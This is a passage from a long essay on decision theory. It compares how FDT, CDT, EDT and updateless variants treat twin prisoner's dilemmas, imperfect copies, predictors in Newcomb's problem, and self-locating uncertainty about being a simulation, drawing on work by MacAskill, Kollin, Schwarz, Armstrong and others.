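Reading from the right, we take an input to *g*, translate it into an input to *f*, apply *f*, and translate the answer back. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and flips the sign of the output, so *f* gives 7336 and *g* gives −7336. We can define φ this way without deciding what the minus sign means.

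The translation works on sets of physical states, because no two presses of a key are exactly alike. It can also be partial, because one calculator might have a key that the other lacks, and breaking one doesn't have to correspond to anything that happens to the other. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the translation only needs to cover "we both cooperate" and "we both defect".

The agent then decides in four steps:

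1. She works out the act that CDT recommends and its expected value. This is her baseline.
2. She searches for relabellings that probably hold between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each relabelling, she finds the policy that would be best if choosing it also set the other process to match. She weights the result by the probability that the relabelling is true, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as it does in the baseline.
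4. She adopts the policy with the highest expected value if it beats the baseline. If none does, she follows CDT.

Suppose an agent expects her twin to defect, so her baseline is to defect and get $1,000. If she is 90% sure that her twin runs an equivalent program, cooperating has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000, so she cooperates.

The search in step 2 uses ordinary methods. Exact copies and faithful simulations are the easiest cases, followed by the same code on another machine. For different code, the agent can compare what the programs do, or test both on a wide range of inputs and look for any that produce different outputs. If someone claims to be a predictor, the agent can check their record and run randomised trials, in case the predictions are based on a gene. She cannot show that her choice determines which gene she carries, so she ignores the gene and follows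 CDT.

The proposal calls a relabelling exploitable if an agent who acts on it does better than the baseline. This is its answer to the objection that, under some relabelling, the US economy runs the same algorithm as a person's brain. The agent must understand the other process well enough to know how changing it would benefit her, and nobody has described a plausible exploitable relabelling between a person's brain and the economy.

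But whether a link is profitable is separate from whether it is real. Suppose the agent has a twin in the usual dilemma and another copy elsewhere, whose cooperation would cost her $2,000,000. She is certain of both links. The link to her twin is exploitable because cooperating would earn her $1,000,000 against a baseline of $1,000. The link to the other copy only makes cooperation worse, so step 4 gives her no reason to adopt it. She therefore cooperates and loses $1,000,000 overall, unless the rules also require her to consider all her probable links together. She should exclude the economy because the mapping is far-fetched, but she should not ignore a well-established link because it is unwelcome.

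The baseline can also lead the agent to defect. Suppose she has cooperated with copies of herself many times and is 99.95% sure that her twin will cooperate today. Defecting is then worth $1,000,500 under CDT, and this is the baseline. If she is 90% sure of the link, cooperating is worth $999,950 under step 3, which is less than the baseline, so she defects. If the link is real, her twin does the same and each gets $1,000. The problem arises because the published steps compare the best policy with the baseline. Comparing both acts under the same relabelling would avoid it, because defecting would then be worth only $100,950.

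### Matching and mismatching

A single choice between two options always has two possible relabellings. One pairs "cooperate" with "cooperate" and "defect" with "defect". The other pairs "cooperate" with "defect" and "defect" with "cooperate". Each is one-to-one, but in the twins' dilemma they give opposite advice:

| Relabelling | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Twins match | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
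| Twins mismatch | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Looking for the most exploitable relabelling would make things worse, because the best result in the table comes from defecting while the twin cooperates. Suppose the agent expects her twin to defect by default, and gives a 40% chance each to the relabelling that makes the twins match and the one that makes them mismatch. Cooperating based on the matching relabelling is worth $400,000, while defecting based on the mismatching one is worth $401,000, so she defects. She cooperates only if she has evidence that the twins match. If she gives matching a 99% chance and mismatching 1%, cooperating is worth $990,000 and defecting is worth $11,000.

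The formula can't supply that evidence from one case, because when two processes each have two possible outputs, one of the relabellings will always match the outputs they return. For example, a coin that lands heads is equivalent to an agent who cooperates if we pair heads with cooperating, and to an agent who defects if we pair heads with defecting.

Comparing the processes on more inputs helps, provided the agent limits the translations she allows. Suppose she compares them on ten inputs, and her own function cooperates on five and defects on the other five. Another process could respond in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. If she keeps the inputs as they are and allows the outputs to be swapped only on all ten at once, two of the 1,024 count as equivalent to hers. If she may also rearrange the inputs in any way, every process that cooperates on exactly five inputs counts, which makes 252 of the 1,024,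 or nearly a quarter.

So the agent can't treat a translation as a link just because she has found one that works. She needs an independent reason to expect it to keep working, such as shared code, a proof, or tests on inputs that she didn't use to construct it. For an exact copy in an identical room, the reason is physical, because the same brain in the same state moves the same hand towards the same button. The copies therefore match under the labels on the buttons, and they can't choose to mismatch even when mismatching would benefit them.

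### Two penny games

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* turns this into an objection to theories based on superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's word for reasoning on the assumption that everyone who thinks as you do will reach the same conclusion. The post describes two games that an agent plays against an exact copy of herself.

In the penny correlation game, two players each pick heads or tails. Each gets one util, a unit of value, if they pick the same side, and nothing otherwise. An agent playing against her copy reasons that it will do whatever she does. She picks heads because it comes first in the alphabet, her copy does too, and both win. Against a stranger who picks at random, she would win half the time.

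The penny anti-correlation game rewards an agent and her copy for picking different sides of a penny. Any fixed rule always loses, because the copy follows it too. The agent's best option is to choose at random, which wins half the time if the two random choices are independent. If identical surroundings make the random choices identical too, she always loses.

Yet each game turns into the other if we swap the names of one player's options. If the second player calls heads "tails" and tails "heads", "pick the same" becomes "pick different". In classical game theory, renaming an option never affects how people should play. But a superrational agent is sure to win "pick the same" and can win "pick different" at most half the time. The post accepts her reasoning in both games and concludes that neither could turn out differently against an exact copy. It argues against the hope that theories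 like TDT would produce a tidier game theory than the classical one.

One reply is that the games only look alike. If two games are the same only when everything relevant to play is the same, then how the options are labeled is part of the game, and these are different games. The author answers that this doesn't explain anything, since someone could use the same reply to defend a theory on which the right move depends on sunspots.

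Another commenter, who works on distributed computing, recognises two standard problems from that field: getting identical machines to agree and getting them to differ. Engineers don't expect a solution to the first to solve the second. Two machines that can communicate can usually manage to differ. Each flips a coin *n* times and sends the results to the other as a binary number, and the machine with the smaller number takes the first role while the other takes the second. With ten flips, the chance of a tie is 1 in 1,024. But the coins must fall independently. The author points out that perfectly identical copies gain nothing from a message, because each would receive exactly what it had just sent.

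A shared signal can also coordinate players by giving them different instructions. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A traffic light lets one go and stops the other, and each has reason to obey if the other does. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. One commenter suggests that people without traffic lights might use another signal from their surroundings, which could help explain why they read entrails.

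The players could use numbers instead, as Dai's two copies did. If player 1 always picks heads and player 2 always picks tails, they win the anti-correlation game every time. But according to the post, if players can see their numbers, the twins in the prisoner's dilemma needn't play alike either. They could follow the policy "player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates", which would bring player 1 $1,001,000.

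## Agents that are similar but not the same

Few agents will meet an exact copy of themselves. The other player in a prisoner's dilemma is more likely to be a sibling or a copy with errors, and a predictor is more likely to use a rough model of the agent than a full simulation.

The simplest way to handle such cases is with a probability. Suppose an agent plays the twins' dilemma against her brother. She thinks that with probability *p* they run the same function on the same input, so their choices match, and that otherwise his choice is independent of hers. Cooperating costs her $1,000 and, with probability *p*, brings her $1,000,000 that she wouldn't otherwise get. She should therefore cooperate whenever *p* × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, or *p* is above 0.001, just like an agent who doubts the link to her twin. The chance that her brother cooperates for reasons of his own doesn't affect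 this.

The threshold for *p* is the cost of cooperating divided by the value of the other player's cooperation. If her brother's cooperation were worth only $3,000 to her and her own still cost $1,000, *p* would have to exceed one third. A family resemblance might justify a *p* of one in a thousand, but it would hardly justify one that high.

*p* measures only her uncertainty, not how similar the two are. One decision theorist suggests imagining an oracle that takes two algorithms and the situations they face, and lists which pairs of outputs are possible. He says fully specified algorithms are always either logically identical or not, and any smooth variation comes from the agent's uncertainty about the other algorithm, its situation, and perhaps the oracle's answer. He says he doesn't know how the oracle would work in general, and he can imagine it implying that humans never correlate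 with anything.

On this view, learning more about her brother could end their cooperation. At a *p* of 30%, cooperating is worth $299,000 more to her than defecting. Suppose she then reads a complete description of his brain and finds that he would play one chess endgame differently than she would. They don't compute exactly the same function, so *p* drops to zero and she defects. If he studies her brain and also defects, each gets $1,000, although neither has learned anything about how the other handles prisoner's dilemmas.

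### Two approximations of one theory

Two followers of FDT might seem safe from this problem. The argument for cooperation in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) is that two agents who know they are following FDT run the same decision-making procedure. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on the theory.)

In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kollin disputes the argument. No real agent can do all the calculations that FDT or UDT calls for, so real agents have to approximate. One might estimate expected values by random sampling, while another plans by rules of thumb. Kollin treats a decision theory as a table that lists an action for every situation, so two approximations with different tables are two different variables in the agent's diagram. Both variables depend on the ideal theory but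 not on each other. When an FDT agent imagines changing the output of her own approximation, the other player's output stays fixed, so both players defect.

Soares and Levinstein have the other prisoner run "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm, but Kollin finds no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough. Kollin compares FDT with an odd version of CDT in which an agent counts every exact physical copy of herself as herself. Two such copies would cooperate, but they would stop if someone painted one of their rooms a slightly different colour. Kollin thinks cooperation between FDT agents is just as fragile.

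Kollin's preferred remedy is a version of UDT that uses conditional probabilities, as EDT does. Suppose an agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, and that each player's approximation gives the ideal answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. The other player then has an 82% chance of cooperating if her approximation returns "cooperate", and an 18% chance if it returns "defect". Her expected payoff is therefore $820,000 for cooperating and $181,000 for defecting. An agent who instead gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating whatever she does expects $500,000 for cooperating and $501,000 for defecting, so she defects.

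Once the agent is certain that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, her own output is no further evidence about the other player, who will cooperate 90% of the time either way. Defecting is then worth $901,000 and cooperating $900,000. Kollin accepts this limit on the method, and also that two agents with little computing power might approximate the evidential theory too badly to cooperate.

Kollin argues that the two players are unlikely to happen to use the same approximation, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference is enough to break the link. But with the payoffs in the twins' dilemma, even a small probability of a match can make cooperating worthwhile. If there were 2,000 equally likely approximations, *p* would be 0.0005 and cooperating would lose an expected $500. If there were only 500, *p* would be 0.002 and cooperating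 would gain an expected $1,000. The argument therefore depends on how finely one divides up the approximations, and Kollin divides them as finely as possible.

Another reply is that both players may follow the ideal theory exactly in easy cases, such as a textbook prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in harder ones. Kollin objects that they would have to draw the line between easy and hard cases in the same place, because a difference over a single situation makes two different tables. This seems too strict, since FDT's equation sets the output for one input at a time, so a disagreement about some other situation needn't matter here. Kollin also argues that most real decisions are too messy for anyone to follow the ideal theory exactly, which is harder to answer.

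A third idea is for each agent to act as if she were choosing the ideal theory's output, since both approximations depend on it. Kollin argues that this fails too, because both agents would defect. Each would think of herself as an ideal reasoner facing someone who only imagines being one, and who will therefore cooperate regardless.

A commenter thinks the post takes the rules for these diagrams too seriously. On this view, people add logical variables to a model of the world as a practical guide to what happens when they decide. Agents with different concerns can draw the diagrams differently, and they don't need a separate variable for each version of the software. An agent could then use one variable for herself and her brother if it predicted their choices well. But her reason for linking their choices then seems hard to distinguish from correlation.

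### Twins with different hats

Intuitions about control are strongest in cases involving perfect copies. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program sit in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too, so either copy can put any sentence it likes on the other's distant whiteboard by writing it on its own whiteboard.

Suppose the copying introduced small errors, or that one copy wears a blue hat and the other a red one. The copies may soon write different things on their whiteboards. They may still be very likely to press the same button in a prisoner's dilemma, and one philosopher who rejects CDT argues that an agent should take this into account. If the other copy cooperates 80% of the time when an EDT agent cooperates and 30% of the time when she defects, she expects $800,000 from cooperating and $301,000 from defecting. In general, an EDT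 agent cooperates if doing so raises the chance that the other player cooperates by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The threshold for *p* is the same number, but *p* is the chance that two functions are identical, while this threshold applies to a correlation.

The same philosopher points out that imperfect twins might match only when something is at stake. In a practice round with play money, an agent might spin around with her eyes shut and press the first button she sees. A perfect copy would still match her, but a slightly different one probably wouldn't. With real money, both would think about the same considerations, and he holds that the correlation when real money is at stake is what matters.

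Small differences in what the twins see can matter more than the colour of a hat. Suppose the agent sees a light that means her twin has already chosen. Some people would then decide that they can't affect his choice and might as well defect. Her twin saw no light when he chose, so she has to ask whether her cooperating after seeing it still makes it more likely that he cooperated.

Schwarz suggests that dissimilar players could cooperate without any link if they cared about each other. In the twins' dilemma, cooperating costs an agent $1,000 and gives her twin $1,000,000, so a CDT agent would cooperate if she valued each dollar her twin received at more than a tenth of a cent. Schwarz would rather build agents like this than FDT agents, though he accepts that they would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Because his proposal changes what the agent wants, it leaves open how a selfish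 agent should treat an imperfect twin.

### A Reversi player and a past self

In 2020, a Reversi player set out to compare their moves with those they had made five years earlier. A person's past self is among the people most similar to them, so the result might give a rough upper limit on how similar two different people are. A chess player had tried something like this with 25 positions from the previous month. He expected to repeat about 80% of his moves but repeated only 10 of the 25 (40%).

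The Reversi player chose 240 positions from 20 games against a computer program in September 2015. They left out most of the opening moves, because many games began alike, and the final ones, which a player can often work out by counting. With the rest of each game hidden, they picked a move and listed every other move that seemed plausible. They skipped 90 positions to save time and dropped 6 more after accidentally seeing the best moves, which left 144.

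The player chose the same move as before in 57% of these positions. In 76%, the old move was among those that now seemed plausible. The player also calculated scores from −1 to 1 that adjusted for chance by giving more weight to matches in positions with more legal moves and none to forced moves. Exact matches scored 0.41 and plausible ones 0.52. Judging by these figures, random play would have repeated about 16% of the moves.

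The experiment didn't compare the player with other people. A stranger of similar strength might have matched the old moves almost as often, because some positions have an obviously good move. The player had also practised again in 2018 and 2020, although they didn't think they had improved overall.

Even a reliable match rate wouldn't give the agent a value for *p*. Two strangers who each independently cooperate 69% of the time will make the same choice in 57% of their prisoner's dilemmas. Neither has reason to treat the other's choice as linked to her own, and cooperating simply costs each of them $1,000.

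### Ordinary correlation or an undefined link

Kollin would let correlations between similar agents count, but many supporters of FDT want a narrower kind of link. In June 2026, a critic of FDT argued that no good narrower link is available. When an agent supposes that her function returned something else, she needs to know whether her brother's function would have changed too. If she answers by asking what she would expect of him on learning what her own function returns, the critic says, FDT becomes an updateless form of EDT. She could instead insist that the link is something other than correlation, but nobody has said what it is.

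The critic's example of the first problem is a predictor who only checks for a gene. Suppose 99% of people who take both boxes carry the gene and 99% of people who take one box lack it. The agent's choice has no effect on her genes, so FDT is supposed to recommend both boxes. But if she learned that her function returns "one box", she would expect to lack the gene and find box B full. Taking one box would again have the higher expected payoff, $990,000 compared with $11,000. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't solve this problem either, since a program could check for the gene.

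This may be less damaging than it sounds, because an updateless EDT agent, like an FDT agent, refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. She compares policies before any letter arrives, when learning that her policy is to pay would give her no evidence about termites.

An agent who follows the evidential theory may also smoke in some versions of the smoking lesion. If the lesion works only by giving people a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. This argument, called the tickle defence, doesn't work if the lesion affects people's reasoning in ways they can't detect. Kollin also mentions a logical version of the smoking lesion, called Troll Bridge, which writers usually count against the evidential theory.

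Correlations between programs can also be hard to learn. Suppose Alice believes that if she cooperated, Bob would defect. She therefore defects, and never finds out whether she was right. Bob might believe that he would cooperate if she did. Both could become excellent at predicting mathematical facts without resolving the disagreement, because they get no feedback about choices that Alice doesn't make. Occasionally acting at random would provide some evidence, but it could also disrupt existing cooperation.

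### Reasoning without correlation

An agent who won't rely on correlation has to reason directly from an impossible supposition, and Schwarz gives three reasons to doubt that she can. First, counterpossibles are again a problem, because if she accepts everything that follows from a false assumption, as mathematicians do, she can conclude anything, even that box B would have contained a round square.

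Schwarz's second worry is that the agent's probabilities break the usual rules, which require her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties. She presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while she supposes something they rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares claim they can adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility from simpler principles of preference. But Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes the agent's probabilities obey those rules.

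The third worry is the closest to the problem of scope. Suppose FDT in fact returns "cooperate" in the twins' dilemma and "one box" in Newcomb's problem. If an agent supposes that it returns "defect" in the twins' dilemma, may she still assume that it returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem? If not, the theory could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. It is equally unclear whether she should change her brother's function, which is another mathematical object, or leave it alone.

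Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use a supposition that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This supposition works well for a predictor who has studied the agent, because if she had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have seen something different. But it doesn't help with her brother, because supposing that she is a different kind of agent gives her no reason to suppose that he is, unless she goes back to relying on correlation.

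The critic goes too far in thinking that FDT gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. Kollin points out that a predictor might approximate the agent's own approximation of the theory. The forecast then depends on how the agent reasons, and she can treat it as varying with her output while allowing for errors. Her brother's reasoning isn't a model of hers, so this argument doesn't apply to him.

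The critic also offers a puzzle in which the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a man who was psychologically identical to her until the game began. He in fact defects. If his choice is fixed, she should defect. But if she defects, they have chosen alike, which suggests that they run the same algorithm and that she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they have chosen differently, so they run different algorithms and she should defect.

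Her reasoning is circular in this way only if she uses their final choices to judge whether they are linked. An FDT agent has to decide whether they are linked before she compares her options, and then stick to that judgment. If the two are linked and he defects, she will defect too, and both will have reasoned badly.

### A predictor who knows only nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running the agent's algorithm. The predictor might know only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or she might have painted a box the agent's favourite colour. Her predictions only need to be slightly better than chance, because an EDT agent will take one box if they are right more than 50.05% of the time.

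In such cases, FDT seems to treat the prediction as a mere statistical regularity and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, since the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a main reason for adopting it. He considers whether the predictor need only run an algorithm similar to the agent's, but a predictor who knows only the agent's nationality isn't running anything like her algorithm.

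Suppose half the players are Scottish and half are English, and that 60% of the Scots take one box and 60% of the English take both. The predictor fills box B for the Scots and leaves it empty for the English. A player who takes one box has a 60% chance of being Scottish, and a player who takes both has a 40% chance. For someone who knows only these chances, taking one box seems to be worth $600,000 and taking both $401,000.

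But most people know where they come from. A Scot who knows how the predictor works can be sure that box B is full, so she gets $1,001,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes only box B. An English player who knows this can be sure that box B is empty, so he gets $1,000 if he takes both and nothing if he takes only box B. EDT tells them both to take both boxes, as CDT and FDT do. EDT and FDT therefore recommend different choices in MacAskill's example only when players don't know enough about the predictor's method or about themselves.

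The example is more awkward for updateless EDT. Suppose an agent compares policies after setting aside her observations, including her nationality. A policy of taking one box may still be evidence that she is Scottish, so she adopts it and follows it even if she knows she is English. Everyone who does this ends up $1,000 poorer. This supports the critic's complaint that ordinary correlation is the wrong kind of link for FDT.

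In the comments, Demski is happy for FDT to recommend taking both boxes in some of these cases. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, where the choice is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, where the prediction depends on the agent's function. The version with transparent boxes is functional but not evidential, so he expects some evidential problems not to be functional. MacAskill replies that the original argument for taking one box never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation.

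Demski also suggests that nationality might hide a weak logical link. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the agent takes both boxes partly because she read it too. If she supposes that she takes one box, she might also suppose that the rest of that 10% do. Demski thinks this change might be too small to affect the prediction.

Whether taking one box helps depends on how close the share of Scots who take one box is to the predictor's cut-off. If the predictor goes by what most Scots do, a change from 45% taking one box to 55% would lead it to fill the box, while a change from 70% to 80% would make no difference. An agent who thinks there is even a 1% chance of being in the first kind of case gains an expected $9,000 by taking one box, since a 1% chance of $1,000,000 is worth $10,000 and the agent gives up only $1,000.

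### Where the verdict changes

MacAskill next objects that FDT's advice changes too suddenly. In one case, a physical process, like the lesion, makes people inclined to take one box and also puts money in box B. FDT treats this as a mere regularity and recommends taking both boxes. In another, a person looks at the process, sees that it will make someone take one box, and puts the money in for that reason. FDT's supporters would presumably now recommend taking one box. MacAskill asks why it should matter that the influence passes through a person, and what FDT would recommend if that person barely understood what she was doing.

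He also imagines making the process itself a little more complicated at each step, until it resembles a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's recommendation from taking both boxes to taking one.

Demski replies that under every decision theory, the recommended act can change abruptly. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny increase in the first act's value can reverse the recommendation. A CDT agent who is unsure which of two causal structures she faces will also switch acts when the probability of one structure crosses an exact threshold. He concludes that MacAskill's real complaint must be about something other than discontinuity.

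This is a good answer when the agent is uncertain. As the process looks more like a predictor, *p* rises gradually, and the recommendation changes when *p* passes 0.001. At that point the two choices are worth the same, so it matters very little which she makes.

This answer is weaker for an agent who knows every detail. If fully specified algorithms are either identical or not, one small change could turn taking one box from a $1,000 loss into a $999,000 gain. CDT has jumps of this size too, for example when a loose wire touches its terminal. But that contact changes what the machine does, whereas MacAskill's process might fill the same boxes for the same people before and after the change.

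The author of pragmatic FDT, which follows CDT unless the agent finds a relabelling she can exploit, accepts the jumps and adds that there are several of them. In his account, the best choice changes as the predictor improves, and changes back if the agent becomes sharp enough to tell when she is in a simulation:

| What the predictor does | What the agent should do | Likely winnings |
|---|---|---|
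| Checks nationality only | Take both boxes | $1,001,000 for a Scot, $1,000 for an English player |
| Judges character by instinct | Usually take both | $1,000 |
| Runs a full simulation | Take one box | $1,000,000 |
| Runs a simulation that the agent can detect | Take one if simulated, both if real | $1,001,000 |

The first row holds even if Scots take one box because they follow something like FDT. A predictor who looks only at nationality will fill the box for a Scot even if that Scot takes both, so a Scot who still takes one box has overestimated how much the prediction depends on their own decision.

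The second row is the least convincing. A judge of character who is right 60% of the time, whichever choice people make, might be reading the agent's decision correctly 20% of the time and tossing a coin otherwise. If so, *p* is 0.2 and taking one box gains $199,000. The predictor's cleverness matters less than what her forecast depends on, and the agent should take both boxes only if it depends on something that wouldn't change with the agent's decision, such as an honest face.

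The agent in the last row does best, but she needs evidence of whether she is the real player or the simulation. A competent predictor would try to withhold that evidence, because a simulation that has it will be a poor guide to what the real player does.

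## Choosing as one instance that does not know which it is

A causal decision theorist who controls only the current run of her decision procedure can still have a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating her, the simulation sees the same two boxes and has the same thoughts about them, so she can't tell whether she is the person in the room or the simulation. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty.

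Let *s* be her probability of being the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If she is the real person, the contents are already in place and taking one box costs $1,000. She should take one box when

*s* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × 1,000

which holds whenever *s* is above 1/1001. With *s* at one half, taking one box comes out $499,500 ahead.

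All this assumes that she cares what the real person receives. A simulated agent who wants money only for herself gains nothing by filling a box that someone else will open, so she might as well act as if she were real and take both boxes.

An FDT agent facing a perfect predictor puts the advantage of taking one box at $999,000, exactly twice the CDT agent's figure. The FDT agent assumes that the prediction and the act change together, whereas the CDT agent thinks she can change only one or the other.

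### How much scope it replaces

In the payment game, suppose *k* players are exact instances of one another. One of them is Ann, and all *k* care only about Ann's money, but none knows whether she is Ann. A player who pays gives Ann $1, but if the payer is Ann, which has probability 1/*k*, Ann also loses $100. Paying therefore changes Ann's expected money by 1 − 100/*k* dollars, which is a loss of $1 when *k* is 50 and a gain of about 33 cents when *k* is 150. These are the all-instances figures, −$50 and +$50, divided by *k*, so the two calculations always agree on whether to pay.

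They agree only to the extent that the players don't know which group they are in. A player who can see which of the eight groups she belongs to knows she is not in any of the others, so she cannot reach the framework-wide figure of +$300.

What the agent cares about matters just as much. In the twins' dilemma, a twin who wants money for herself, whichever room she is in, gains $1,000 by defecting in either room, so not knowing which room she is in gives her no reason to cooperate. An FDT agent with the same selfish aim cooperates because she links her twin's choice to her own. Self-locating uncertainty can replace that link only for someone who cares about the same people whichever room she turns out to be in.

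### Turning dependence into simulations

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask when this method lets a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about where she is follow the policy that looks best in advance.

In one of their cases, the predictor is right 75% of the time. In advance, the expected value is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, decides at random whether to fill box B if it lands heads, and simulates her if it lands tails. She might then be the real person after heads, the real person after tails, or the simulation after tails.

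Philosophers disagree about how to divide her credence. The problem resembles Sleeping Beauty, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and she can't remember any earlier waking. "Thirders" give each of the three positions a probability of one third. "Halfers" keep the probability of heads at one half and split the other half equally between the two tails positions, so *s* is one quarter.

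A thirder and a halfer both take one box when the prize is $1,000,000, but they can choose differently when it is smaller. If box B might hold $2,500, taking one box is worth $1,875 in advance and taking both is worth $1,625. A thirder takes one box, calculating that it is better by about $167, which is the $250 advantage divided by 1.5, the average number of runs. A halfer takes both, calculating that one box is worse by $125. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein showed in 1997 that, when every link runs through exact copies, a CDT agent with thirder credences can always follow the policy that is best in advance.

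Cooper and colleagues extend this to looser links, where another player cooperates with probability F(*p*) if the agent cooperates with probability *p*. In their example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. In one version, Theodora's probability of cooperating on each occasion is F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. She would behave exactly this way if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore assign probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being one of the six simulations.

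An exact replacement like this exists only if F can be written as a polynomial in *p* and 1 − *p* with no negative coefficients. If F is only continuous, the agent can imagine larger and larger sets of simulations that approximate it more and more closely. If F is differentiable, she can also use simulations that reproduce only the effects of small departures from the policy she expects to follow.

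The paper's other proposal, "generalised generalised thirding", doesn't use simulations. It weights the agent's credence in being another player by how strongly that player's behaviour responds to small changes in her own. In a second version of the twins' case, this can give Dorothea a 1/6 chance of being herself, where cooperating loses her 2 units, and a 5/6 chance of being Theodora, where it has a 20% chance of gaining her 3. Cooperating then has an expected gain of 1/6 of a unit.

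Whenever F has a slope everywhere, a CDT agent can follow any policy that is best in advance under this proposal. The results assume that players randomise independently each time they choose. They fail for some discontinuous links, such as one where a tiny change in *p* switches the other player's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such case no reasonable beliefs about location would work. Reasonable beliefs, roughly, give some credence to being each exact copy that might exist and none to situations that can't arise.

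### Good policies and bad ones

Poor policies can pass the same test as the best one. In the version with three simulations, Dorothea does best by cooperating about 88% of the time, which is worth 2.19 units. But if she expects always to defect, she has no reason to change, even though always defecting is worth only 2.08. She can even settle on cooperating 36% of the time, the worst policy available, which is worth 1.68.

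Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* had proved a similar result for agents without memory. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for the thirders' rule. The best policy must meet her condition, but a policy that meets it may not be the best.

A variant of the absent-minded driver puzzle shows why. A road has two identical exits, and a driver who reaches one can't remember whether she has already passed the other. Leaving at the first pays $1,000, leaving at the second pays nothing, and driving past both pays $2,000. Suppose she decides only what to do now and expects to take any exit she sees. Then she must be at the first exit, and driving on would only bring her to the second, where she would leave with nothing. So she takes the first exit and gets $1,000. An agent who treats both choices as one compares $1,000 with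 $2,000 and drives on. Someone who controls only the present run has to hold her other choices fixed, even when all of them are bad.

The method also takes F as given. An agent playing against her brother must know how his choice varies with hers before she can calculate her chance of being him. Cooper and colleagues judge a policy as EDT would, by what the agent should expect given that she follows it. So if a predictor based its prediction on the agent's DNA, taking one box would still look best in advance, and the CDT agent would in effect need some credence in being the DNA test.

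### Linking the copies without locating them

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) uses no probabilities about location. In its version of Sleeping Beauty, a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, someone offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Her two selves after tails are identical, so they both buy or both refuse. Armstrong asks which joint choice is better, using only the ordinary 50% chance of tails.

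If the coupon costs £*x* and all the money goes to a single cause, buying brings in ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, or 1 − 1.5*x*. She should buy below £2/3. But the price changes with what she values:

| What she cares about | Highest price she should pay |
|---|---|
| A cause, or the total welfare of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | £1/2 |
| Herself, as one physical body | £2/3 |
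| Herself, as whoever has her psychology | £1/2 |

The last two rows differ in how they treat the world where the coin lands heads and an identical woman exists in the agent's place. An agent who identifies with her body doesn't count that woman's losses, while one who identifies with her psychology does. So two selfish agents who agree on which choices are linked can still pay different prices.

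Armstrong defines a linking between non-identical agents as a restriction on the joint choices they could make. A linking is self-confirming if the agents will make it true once they both believe it. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone else who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking.

In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, because two players who believe it both cooperate. "We will choose differently" is not self-confirming, because each player who believes it expects the other to cooperate and so defects, which means they choose alike. This rules out the mismatching relabelling that caused trouble for pragmatic FDT, but it doesn't rule out CDT. Armstrong notes that "the other player will choose as if we were independent" is also self-confirming, since two players who believe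 it both defect, which makes the belief true.

He also gives an example in which the choices are only partly linked. Each of two women has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes its colour. They can safely assume that they will choose alike if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above £2/3. In between, neither will buy, but they can't use this as a premise, because if both assumed that they would choose alike, a woman who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse.

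This account of partial similarity is more precise than a single probability *p*, since it specifies the prices at which two people are linked. But Armstrong leaves out links that are likely but not certain. He also assumes that the players agree on how to divide their gains, because agents who differ may disagree about who should get more.

### Whether the number of runs matters

A predictor could simulate someone once and use the result to fill boxes for many exact copies of her. If there are *n* real players and she thinks she is equally likely to be any one of them or the simulation, her chance of being the simulation is only 1/(*n* + 1). So when *n* is large, she seems to have little reason to take one box.

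Whether it does depends on whose money she has in mind. Here is the expected change from taking one box instead of both:

| Whose money she cares about | 1 player | 100 players | 10,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the real players' | +$499,500 | +$989,109 | +$998,900 |
| One particular player's | +$499,500 | +$9,891 | +$100 |
| Her own if she is real, one player's if she is simulated | +$499,500 | +$8,911 | −$900 |

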